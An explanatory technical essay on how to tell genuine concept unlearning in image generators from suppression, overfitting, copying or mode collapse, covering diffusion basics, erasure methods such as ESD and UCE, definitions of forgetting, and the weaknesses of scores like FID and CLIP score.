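# Telling real concept unlearning from overfitting in generative models

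## Background: generators and the edits that remove concepts

Concept unlearning, or concept erasure, means editing a trained generative model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as cats, a living painter's style, a particular person's face, or nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) gives the usual motive. Developers train text-to-image models on web-scale collections of captioned images that nobody can filter exhaustively, so the models can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content. A good edit removes the chosen concept, called the *target concept*, and leaves the model's other abilities unchanged.

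It is difficult to check whether an edit has removed a concept. When the target concept no longer appears, the *edited model* may have lost it. The model may also still be able to generate the concept, but no longer from the prompt used, or the edit may have narrowed the model's outputs until it repeats the examples meant to preserve its other abilities. To understand how these different causes can produce the same result, it helps to know how the *original model* generates an image and which parts of the model an edit changes.

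### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most research on concept erasure concerns diffusion models, which Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, a textbook, treats as the driving force behind current generative systems. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality images. Training begins with a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

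x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The quantity ᾱ_t shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the first steps add little noise and the last leaves an image that is almost entirely noise. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and ε.

Sampling, which makes a new picture, reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network predicts and adds back a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) kept the same training and sampled 10 to 50 times faster. Its method can also run without the fresh noise, so that the prompt and the starting noise alone determine the picture. Changing the starting noise gives a different picture for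 the same prompt. Researchers can also hold the noise constant, by fixing the random "seed", and compare the original and edited models picture by picture.

Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator that much of this research edits, works on a compressed version of the image. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder that expands the finished result into pixels.

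The prompt enters as an extra input to the denoising network. In simpler generators a class label such as "airplane" does the same job. On its own this steers the image rather weakly, so most systems add *classifier-free guidance*, the method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the prompt is sometimes missing, and the same network thereby learns to predict noise both with a prompt c and without one. For a text model, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, "without one" can simply mean an empty caption, ∅. Sampling then combines the two predictions:

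guided noise = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction. With s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger s exaggerates the prompt's contribution but reduces the variety of the samples. In Ho and Salimans's toy example of three clouds of points, one for each class, stronger guidance crowds each class's samples into a smaller region, away from the other classes. A drop in variety after an edit is therefore evidence about the edit only if the original and edited models ran at the same guidance strength.

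A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses one network to compress images into short vectors and another to turn such vectors into images. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment from the preceding text. Some recent image generators build images piece by piece in a similar way, and *Obliviate* (2026) applies concept erasure to these models.

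### Neurons, weights and attention

A *weight* is a number, set by training, that multiplies a signal passing from one unit of a network to the next. A *neuron* is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The literature uses these terms a little loosely. For example, *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) works on the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion, each of which has two grids of weights with a non-linear function between them, and calls a single entry in the second grid a "weight neuron". From here on, a *neuron mask* means a selection of units or individual weights that an edit sets to zero or allows to change.

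An attention layer lets one set of items draw information from another. In *cross-attention*, the positions in a half-finished image draw on the words of the prompt, which is how a word acquires its visual meaning. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. Each image position produces a vector called a query. The text encoder has already given each word a vector c, called its embedding. Two grids of weights, W_k and W_v, turn that embedding into a key (W_k c) and a value (W_v c). The layer compares queries with keys to score how relevant each word is to each position, converts the scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. If the prompt is "a cat on a sofa", the positions where an animal is taking shape draw heavily on the value for "cat".

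*Self-attention*, in which image positions draw on one another, is not tied to the prompt in this way. In the earlier paper on erasure, Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention supplied car features in both cases. An edit confined to cross-attention therefore changes how the model responds to a word but leaves much of the network that draws the object unchanged.

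### Why developers edit a finished model

Removing a concept such as cats from the training data and retraining from scratch is rarely practical for a large generator. According to Gandikota and colleagues, Stability AI's second version of Stable Diffusion, trained on data filtered to exclude explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours, yet users complained about its image quality and it still produced explicit content. Heng and Soh (2023) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that each new concept requires retraining again. Filtering the training data also has side effects that are hard to foresee, since it can expose another kind of unwanted content or introduce a new bias. Filtering the finished images takes little compute, but anyone with the code and weights of an open model can switch the filter off. Editing the model's weights avoids, at least in principle, both full retraining and reliance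 on a removable filter. Researchers still use the *retrained model* as a reference when they have the resources to train one.

Concepts also differ from the records that machine unlearning was first developed to handle. The field grew in response to data-protection rules such as the right to be forgotten, and its standard task is to undo the influence of particular data points (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *SalUn*). Nobody can list the data points that taught a model what nudity looks like or how a given painter handles light, because they are a large and unknown part of the training set. An edit therefore needs something to stand in for the concept.

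The *forget set* contains the examples or prompts that represent the target concept during the edit. The *retain set* contains those that the edit uses to preserve everything else. Fan and colleagues define the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set, which suits small models. For generators trained on web data, *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) allows the retain set to be any data outside the forget set on which performance should not drop. Heng and Soh's method needs no training data, because the original model generates samples of what it should remember before the edit begins.

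The retain set is always a sample. The edit should preserve the model's ability to generate horses, kitchens, bridges and everything else users might request, but the retain set can cover only some of these. The natural way to check the rest is to test the model on *held-out retained data*, which are examples or prompts of the same kind that the edit never used.

### The main families of edit

*Neuron masking* switches off the weights or units that respond to the target concept. Chavhan and colleagues compare the model's responses to prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", then set about 0.12% of its weights to zero without further training.

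*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually brief. In the version that uses both sets, one part of the training objective changes what the model does with target prompts and another part holds the retain set steady. Fan and colleagues, for example, minimise

(error between the target prompt's noise prediction and that of a different prompt) + β · (ordinary training error on the retain set)

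where the number β sets how much the second part counts. They also restrict the changes to weights that a mask selects. The retain set here exerts direct pressure on the weights at every step, which is exactly what it is for, and it is also how a model can end up fitted too closely to it.

*Gradient ascent* adjusts the model's weights to increase its error on the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training. The method doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, or when the error is high enough. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as markedly unstable in large models.

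*Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD), the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise with the prompt c and without it, and fine-tuning pulls the edited model's prediction for that prompt towards

ε(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with its plus sign changed to a minus, and η sets the strength. After the edit, the prompt "a cat" steers the picture away from cats. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention weights and suits a named style, while ESD-u changes the remaining weights and is better for a concept like nudity, which can appear in a picture even when no word in the prompt refers to it. Neither variant uses a retain set.

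*Unified Concept Editing* (UCE) dispenses with training. It rewrites the cross-attention weights W_k and W_v in closed form, meaning that a formula delivers the new weights in a single calculation, in less than a minute. The input is a list of phrases to edit, each with a destination phrase, and a list of phrases to preserve. For each grid of weights, the new version W minimises

Σ ‖W c_i − W_old c′_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

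The first sum runs over the edited phrases and makes each embedding c_i (say, "cat") behave as its destination c′_i (say, "dog") used to. The second runs over the preserved phrases and keeps their keys and values where they were. Neither sum constrains phrases that are on neither list. Gandikota and colleagues introduced the preserve list because, in an earlier closed-form method, an edit that made doctors female could make teachers female too. The approach is still in use. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the same objective to produce weights that are mostly zeros, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) takes UCE as a baseline because it requires no retraining and does not depend on a particular architecture.

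With every method, the model still produces an image when prompted for the removed concept, and this image is called the *replacement output*. In some methods the developer chooses it. UCE can map an artist's name to plain "art", and Heng and Soh's method lets the user pick anything from random pixels to a realistic, harmless substitute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another approach, which fine-tunes the model to treat the concept as a member of a broader category. With gradient ascent, no one chooses the replacement, and it is whatever the altered weights produce. If a model produces a dog when prompted for a cat, the developer may therefore have chosen that replacement, or it may be accidental.

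### Overfitting, memorisation and mode collapse

A model *overfits* when it does well on the examples it was trained on but worse on new examples of the same kind. After an edit whose retain set includes "a horse in a field", an overfitted generator might draw that scene well but draw "a horse on a beach", which was not in the set, badly.

*Memorisation* means that a model has stored particular training examples closely enough to reproduce them. For example, given the title of a famous photograph, the model generates that photograph with its original framing. According to the UCE paper, researchers have found that diffusion models can reproduce some copyrighted training images nearly verbatim, so the original model may have memorised images before anyone edits it.

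*Mode collapse* occurs when a generator's outputs cover only a small part of the variety they should. For example, the prompt "a dog" produces the same brown terrier from every starting noise. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as one breed in one pose.

These faults often occur together, but none implies the others. A generator that has memorised ten thousand photographs can still produce images that look varied. One that has collapsed may keep producing the same terrier, even if that terrier matches no photograph in any dataset. An overfitted generator may fail on new prompts without copying any image.

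Suppose a developer has edited a model to forget cats, using a retain set that includes some photographs of dogs. The prompt "a cat" now returns the same dog, in the same pose on the same lawn, even with new starting noise, and a thousand attempts produce no cat. The weights that drew cats may be gone, or the edit may have only rerouted the word "cat" and left the model able to draw cats from some other prompt. The dog may be a photograph from the retain set that the model now reproduces, or a new image on which its outputs have collapsed. Some of these can be true at once, since a model that repeats one retained photograph for "a cat" may still be able to draw cats. Telling the cases apart requires observations that would differ between them.

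## What counts as forgetting, and the four possible outcomes

Whether an edited model has forgotten cats depends on what forgetting means, and researchers use at least three definitions. They may compare the edited model with a retrained model, check only whether the concept appears in the outputs, or test whether the model can still produce it. An edit can satisfy one definition and fail another, so a claim that an edit worked is hard to assess without knowing which definition its author used.

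### Matching a retrained model

Under the traditional definition, which comes from data deletion, a model has forgotten the forget set if it behaves as though it had never trained on that data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) applies this definition to image classifiers that must forget a whole class. A classifier retrained without cats still divides its probability among the remaining classes when shown a picture of a cat, and similar classes get more of it. Existing methods lower the probability of "cat" without reproducing that division, so an attacker who examines the probabilities of neighbouring classes can detect the forgotten images.

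Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, give the usual formal version, which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what anyone can learn about one person's data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so repeated retraining produces a spread of slightly different models. Repeated editing can produce a spread too. The definition compares the two. For every set T of possible models, both of these must hold:

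P(edited model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(edited model is in T) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, editing and retraining produce exactly the same distribution of models.

The definition limits unwanted outputs only as far as retraining does. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001, and T contains every model that draws a cat in at least half of its pictures for the prompt "a cat". If 2% of retraining runs produce a model in T, then at most about 2.3% of edits may produce one (1.105 × 2% + 0.1%). But if 60% of retraining runs produce one, the second inequality requires at least 54% of edits to do the same.

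Alkhatib and colleagues base their main objection on this dependence. They prompted CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, for well-known characters. It drew a recognisable SpongeBob, as well as Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The copyrighted images were never in its training data, so retraining without them would change nothing. A copyright holder could still reasonably object to the pictures, but a definition based on retraining offers no remedy.

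Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, had already used CommonCanvas to make the same point about Mickey Mouse. They note that its training data include people's own photographs of the character, taken at places such as Disney World. Alkhatib and colleagues likewise think that licensed photographs showing features of the characters probably explain their results. So although CommonCanvas never trained on the copyrighted images, it had encountered the characters. Alkhatib and colleagues also present individual pictures from chosen seeds, at guidance strengths between 10 and 20, which shows that the model can draw the characters but not how often it does.

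Someone still has to decide which data to leave out when retraining a model, and Bogen and colleagues argue that this choice has no obvious answer. Removing every copyrighted image of Spider-Man would leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. Removing comic books, spiders and everything red and blue would probably work, but the model would lose far more than the character. A developer who wants a reference model trained without cats must likewise decide whether to remove a kitchen photograph with a cat asleep in the corner, and perhaps whether to remove images of lions.

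Two further objections matter less for concept erasure. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that models with nearly identical weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in the classifier ResNet-50, which changed its weights by under 2% overall but reduced its accuracy by 19.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to distrust methods that only measure the distance between two sets of weights. But the inequalities above cover every possible set T, including sets defined by what the models draw, so they do constrain behaviour.

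The other objection is that an edit may not be able to reach the target at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use a simpler version of the definition, which requires the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on test data to stay below a tolerance. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models on four datasets in turn, one of which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and changed only that dataset's position in the sequence. Removing it leaves the same three datasets in the same order, so all four versions share one retrained reference. Yet the versions diverged under the same unlearning procedure. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them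 last.

For linear regression, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between two such models grows exponentially with the number of gradient-ascent steps, so they cannot both stay close to the same reference. Their result applies only to edits that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it does not cover the many concept edits that fine-tune with a retain set.

### Keeping the concept out of the outputs

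If the goal is to remove cats, the obvious definition of forgetting is that the model never produces one. Liu and colleagues measure this as the share of unwanted outputs that no prompt can make the edited model produce. They also compute this score for unwanted outputs that were not used in the edit, because a model that no longer produces fifty particular cat pictures may still produce others.

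Nobody can try every prompt. In practice, researchers generate pictures from a list of target prompts, run a detector over them and report the *forgetting accuracy*, which is the share in which the detector finds no target concept. Alkhatib and colleagues would turn this into a statistical guarantee with two parts. A grading rule counts each output as a success or a failure, and the edited model must satisfy

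P(success on retained inputs) ≥ 1 − α

P(failure on target inputs) ≥ β

If success means drawing what the prompt describes, then α = 0.05 and β = 0.99 would require the model to succeed on at least 95% of retained prompts and fail to draw a cat on at least 99% of cat prompts. Anyone with suitable test prompts can check these numbers without a retrained model.

The guarantee holds only if prompts resemble those used to establish it, and Alkhatib and colleagues accept that deliberate probing can break this condition. Their own example shows that a little probing may be enough. They tested a version of the Llama 2 language model that its developers had edited to forget the Harry Potter novels. When they described a sport played on broomsticks, without naming the series, the model answered "Quaffle", the name of a ball in that sport, and attributed it to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld*.

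This definition also leaves open how the concept became absent. A filter that blocks every picture of a cat would satisfy it, even though the generator behind the filter can still draw cats. A filter may be enough for a company that controls access to its model, but not for an openly released model, because users can remove the filter.

### Losing the ability

The most demanding definition is that the model can no longer produce the concept by any route that depends on what it learned before the edit. From here on, *removal* means that the edited model has lost this ability, and *suppression* means that the concept is absent under ordinary prompts but the ability remains. Whatever allows a suppressed model to produce the concept is its *residual knowledge*. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" differently, for taking particular data out of a model's training.)

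An experiment with language models shows that even a close match in outputs does not establish removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. After brief training on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model therefore recovered Korean faster because its weights retained something from its original training, which comparing outputs had not revealed.

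A concept counts as forgotten if bringing it back is no easier than getting it from a model that never learned it. The definition has to be comparative because a model can reacquire an ability it has lost. Any generator that can draw dogs will learn to draw cats if someone trains it on enough cats. It might even produce something close to a cat from what it knows about dogs and foxes.

### The retrained model as a control

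Although a retrained model fails as a definition of success, this comparison needs one as a control. Suppose a detector finds cats in 3% of the edited model's pictures. If it also finds cats in 3% of a retrained model's pictures, the detector is probably mistaking other animals for cats, or the remaining data are enough to produce a few cats. If it finds none in the retrained model's pictures, the edited model's 3% is worth investigating. The same reasoning applies to relearning speed, the variety of the outputs and any other measurement without a natural zero.

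One retrained model is a weak control, because two retraining runs also differ from each other. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one class and used the differences among them as a reference range. One measure, CKA, scores how similarly two networks represent the same images internally, with 1 as the maximum. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained classifiers scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. A classifier produced by SCRUB, an unlearning method, averaged 0.52 against the retrained classifiers, even though its accuracy of 0% on the forgotten class and 99% on the others suggested complete success.

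Yong and colleagues also checked the range with a further retrained classifier. The check passed on five of their six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. They take a score outside the range to show that the edited model differs from retrained ones, but they do not treat a score inside it as proof of forgetting. A score outside the range also does not show that the missing class is recoverable, since a badly damaged network will differ from a retrained one too.

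Retraining a large generator is so expensive that researchers usually have to compare the edited model with the original instead. That comparison shows how much the edit changed the model, but not how a model trained without the concept would behave. The best-controlled evidence therefore comes from small models, which are cheaper to retrain.

### Two questions and four outcomes

Deciding between removal and suppression settles only what happened to the target concept. The edit may also have changed how the model handles everything else, in particular whether it can still draw things that were not in the retain set. Long fine-tuning, for example, could overwrite the weights used to draw cats and also fit the model too closely to its retained pictures. A model can therefore lose the concept and overfit at the same time, and evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

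An invented example shows all four combinations. A small generator draws ten classes from short prompts: cats, dogs, horses, deer, birds, frogs, cars, trucks, planes and ships. A developer edits it to forget cats, using a retain set of 2,000 captioned pictures from each of the other nine classes. The dogs in those pictures stand on lawns, lie on sofas and run along beaches, but none is on a boat. The developer generates 1,000 pictures for each prompt, then trains the edited model briefly on fifty pictures of cats and tries "cat" again. The table gives invented counts of the pictures, out of 1,000, that show what the prompt describes.

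| Model | "cat" | "dog" | "a dog on a boat" | "cat" after brief relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 960 | 950 | 900 | – |
| Retrained without cats | 8 | 951 | 893 | 120 |
| Concept removed, model generalises | 6 | 948 | 887 | 131 |
| Concept suppressed, model generalises | 5 | 950 | 890 | 914 |
| Concept removed, model overfitted | 4 | 962 | 312 | 117 |
| Concept suppressed, model overfitted | 6 | 959 | 305 | 902 |

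The "cat" and "dog" columns are almost the same for all four edited models, so a developer who looked only at those columns would report four equally successful edits.

If the edit removed cats and left the rest of the model intact, the prompt "cat" produces a changing assortment of deer, dogs and frogs. "Dog" produces dogs of many breeds, and "a dog on a boat" produces dogs on boats, although the retain set has no such pictures. After relearning, the model produces a few cats, most of them close to the fifty training pictures. The retrained model does about as well, so the edited model seems to have had no head start.

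If the edit only suppressed cats, the pictures for the first three prompts could look the same. But after relearning, the model draws 914 cats, including breeds and poses that were not in the fifty pictures. It could hardly have learned those from the fifty pictures, so it must have kept them from before the edit.

An overfitted model that has truly lost the concept of cats might respond to "cat" with a brown dog on a lawn. For "dog", it draws sharp, convincing dogs slightly more reliably than the original model, because the edit trained it on pictures like these. For "a dog on a boat", it usually draws the dog on the lawn again, or a dog beside a grey smear where the boat should be. Relearning brings back few cats, as in the retrained model.

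The last model can still draw cats, since brief relearning produces 902 of them. The edit changed what the model draws for "cat" and made it worse at drawing dogs in new settings. This model is the easiest to misjudge because it draws the same brown dog for "cat", the same good dogs for "dog" and the same lawn in place of the boat, which makes it look as if the dog has replaced the cat inside the model.

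Real results will rarely be this clear. A model that drew 450 cats after relearning would fall between removal and suppression, and one that drew 700 dogs on boats would be only mildly overfitted. A heavily damaged model might relearn the concept slowly because it learns everything slowly, which could be mistaken for removal.

### Copying, mode collapse and general damage

The count of dogs on boats shows whether the model generalises, but not what is wrong with its pictures. Three other faults are easy to confuse with overfitting and with one another.

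*Copying* means that outputs are closer to particular retain-set examples than fresh examples of the same kind are. Formal copying tests make this comparison explicitly, which is important because any two photographs of brown dogs on lawns look somewhat alike. Suppose that all 1,000 pictures for "dog" are near-duplicates of retain-set photographs, and that together they reproduce almost 800 different ones. Across all nine classes, the model could copy thousands of photographs. Its outputs would then look nearly as varied as the retain set itself, even though none of the dogs would be new.

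With *mode collapse*, the 1,000 dogs might all be versions of six animals, none of which appears in the retain set. A copying test would miss this, and a detector might too, since each of the six is plainly a dog. The model may also be able to put all six on boats. If every prompt for a dog returns the same photograph from the retain set, the model is both copying and collapsed.

With *general damage*, quality falls on seen and unseen prompts alike. A model that drew recognisable dogs in only 400 pictures for "dog" and 380 for dogs on boats would be a poor generator but not an overfitted one, because it would do about as badly on both. Yong and colleagues report a real case among their classifiers. An unlearning method called UNSIR reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, a perfect score for forgetting, but accuracy on the retained classes also fell, from 98% to 28%.

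It also matters which prompts show the fault. A model might draw the same dog every time for "cat" but still draw a wide range of dogs for "dog". Then only the replacement output has collapsed, perhaps because the developer chose a single substitute, and the model may still handle everything else normally. If the outputs for "dog" collapse, the edit has damaged something it was supposed to preserve.

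## Why the usual scores cannot tell the outcomes apart

Researchers usually judge an edit by how often a detector still finds the target concept, how often a classifier recognises the retained classes, how well each picture matches its prompt, and how closely the pictures as a group resemble a reference set. These scores take little compute, and they reveal when an edit has failed outright or wrecked the model. However, a program that only returned stored pictures from the retain set, without generating any, could score almost perfectly on all of them.

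### Scores that judge one picture at a time

Papers differ in what they call forgetting accuracy, the share of images generated from target prompts in which a detector does not find the target concept. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of objects drawn in 50 artistic styles, calls it "unlearn accuracy". *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "forgetting accuracy" for the share in which the detector finds the target, so its ideal score is 0%.

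Some generators take no prompt, so there is no target prompt to test. Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, removed features such as beards from face generators. They drew 10,000 random pictures from each model and reported the *target ratio*, which is the share that contains the feature. Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, instead report the reduction relative to the original model, which they call the percentage of unlearning:

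PUL = (N_original − N_edited) / N_original × 100

N is the number of target pictures among 15,000 random ones. If the original model generates 1,500 cats and the edited model generates 15, the target ratio falls from 10% to 0.1% and PUL is 99%.

*Retained accuracy* measures how often a classifier finds what the prompt requested in images of concepts other than the removed one. *UnlearnCanvas* splits this score in two. If the edit removes Van Gogh's style, in-domain accuracy covers the other styles and cross-domain accuracy covers objects such as dogs. If only in-domain accuracy falls, that suggests the edit damaged styles in general.

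The *CLIP score* uses CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. A high average on retained prompts suggests the model still follows them, and a low score against the target's name suggests the concept is absent.

Each of these scores averages separate judgements of individual pictures, so it does not measure how the pictures relate to one another. A thousand copies of one good dog picture can therefore score as well as pictures of a thousand different dogs.

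### What FID measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare whole sets. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, or features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features in a reference set r and a generated set g:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The covariance measures how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores mean the two sets are more alike.

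With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations:

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose the reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.0. One edited model keeps the mean but loses variety, so its standard deviation falls to 0.8 and its FID is (1.0 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Another keeps its variety, but every picture has shifted by 0.2, perhaps because the edit slightly blurred everything. Its FID is also 0.2² = 0.04. The first model has started to collapse and the second has suffered mild general damage, but they get the same score. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) repeats this criticism for real generators, noting that FID does not separate a model that has dropped many modes from one whose pictures are poor on average.

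FID can also miss a collapse altogether. If the reference feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that produces only the values −1 and 1, equally often, has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is zero. An exact match is much less likely across 2,048 features, but FID still compares only the means and covariances of the two sets.

FID is more useful for detecting severe damage, which a perfect forgetting score can hide. In *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025), Panda, Varun and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits to forget the digit 1. After one pass over the forget set, PUL was 75% and FID was 14. After five passes, PUL reached 100%, but FID had risen to 219. Huang and colleagues report a similar case with Selective Amnesia, Heng and Soh's method. The classifier found no cockatoos in the edited model's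 pictures, but FID on the remaining classes was 349, compared with 14 for Huang and colleagues' own method.

Small differences in FID mean much less. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a public contest to generate pictures of dogs. The contest scored entries once with Inception features and once with features from another network, NASNet. Only one entry was in the top five by both scores. The NASNet score also used additional dog photographs, so the choice of network may not explain the whole difference.

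### A lookup table that passes every test

A lookup table could replace the invented generator that must forget cats. The table holds the retain set of 18,000 captioned pictures, 2,000 from each of nine other classes. For the prompt "dog", it returns one of its dog pictures at random. For "cat", it returns a random picture from any of the nine classes.

The program gets excellent results on every score, although it never generates an image. Its forgetting accuracy is almost 100%, because the classifier would label one of its pictures "cat" only by mistake. Its retained accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on real photographs, and its CLIP score for the prompt "dog" is as high as that of real dog photographs. Its FID against the retain set is close to zero, because the pictures it returns are a random sample from that set.

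Measuring FID against held-out retained data wouldn't help much, because the stored and held-out pictures come from the same source and so have nearly equal means and covariances. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* computed FID against both training and test images for models that had memorised their training data, and found that FID was not sensitive to the memorisation.

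Unusual prompts would reveal the table, but only with a suitable score. For "a dog on a boat", the table returns a dog on a lawn, which a classifier that checks only for dogs would mark as correct. A model can therefore score 100% on erasure while losing the ability to combine objects. The CLIP score would probably fall if the evaluation included such prompts.

Contestants in the dog competition submitted something close to a lookup table, which no one would release as an edited model. They had 20,579 photographs to train on, and each entry consisted of 10,000 generated pictures. Some built a GAN whose discriminator learned only to recognise the training photographs. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator to produce pictures it would accept, with each input code tied to one photograph. Bai and colleagues found that entries using this and other forms of memorisation had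 the best FIDs.

Deliberate cheating is only part of the problem. Bai and colleagues found that, among 500 legitimate entries, FID had a correlation above 0.95 with the average distance from a generated picture to its nearest training photograph. Some correlation is natural, because better pictures of dogs look more like photographs of dogs, but it remained high among the top 100 entries, where people could barely see a difference in quality. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) describes a less systematic example, in which researchers working with a standard set of small photographs happened to recognise several training images of cars in samples that others had published from models with impressive scores.

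Memorisation can make FID deceptively low, so *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) selected its models using both FID and a measure of memorisation.

### The choice of reference set

An FID score depends on the pictures in the reference set. Papers on unlearning use different reference sets, so the same edit can look better or worse depending on the paper.

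When FID is computed against the full training data, correct removal makes the score worse because those data still contain the target concept. Suppose a feature equals 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else, and cats make up 10% of the data. The reference mean is then 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A model that never generates cats has 0 for both, which gives an FID of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A model that still generates 10% cats after the edit has an FID of 0.

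Moon and colleagues used this reference set, and their results show the effect. For a GAN trained on handwritten digits, FID was 2.32 before the edit and 3.35 after it had removed thick strokes. Their comparison model, trained without thick digits, scored 3.40. Without that comparison, the increase from 2.32 would look like damage. (The paper's main text describes the comparison model as trained from scratch, but the appendix describes it as the original model with further training.)

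Using the *retain set* as the reference avoids this fault, but the score then improves when outputs are close to the pictures used in the edit. Panda and colleagues call their version u-FID. They let one baseline fine-tune on the retained data for a single pass and gave no other method those data. That baseline had the lowest u-FID for all six classes they tested. For the digit 1 it scored 5.9, and the next best method scored 14.4. It also removed more of the target each time, so it may have been the better edit, and one pass makes large-scale copying unlikely. But u-FID cannot show how much of its lead came from closeness to the reference pictures. *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, can similarly improve FID because it samples from the retained data.

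A developer without the training data can use the original model's outputs as the reference. A low score then means the edit changed little, which is desirable for retained prompts but not for target prompts. Any faults in the original model also become part of the reference. *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* makes a looser comparison, in which the edited model's FID against real images should stay near the original model's. It suggests that differences up to 0.5 are usually imperceptible and differences above 1.0 are noticeable. Two models with equal FIDs can still have different faults, as the single-feature example showed.

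The fourth option is a retrained model's outputs. Tiwary and colleagues introduced the score that uses these outputs, Ret-FID, and it can change which edit looks better. They compared two ways of making a GAN forget the digit 4, both with a PUL of about 94%. ℓ1-sparse drives many weights towards zero, while extrapolation moves the weights away from those of a copy trained to draw only the target.

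| Edit | FID against retained data | Ret-FID |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| Extrapolation | 17.9 | 27.8 |

Extrapolation scores better against real digits and much worse against the retrained model. The retrained model is the more relevant reference if the aim is to match retraining, but the lookup table would also score well against it. FID is the same in either direction, and the retrained GAN's own FID against the retained digits was 5.24. A table of those digits would therefore have a Ret-FID of about 5.24, lower than any of the ten edits Tiwary and colleagues tested on this digit.

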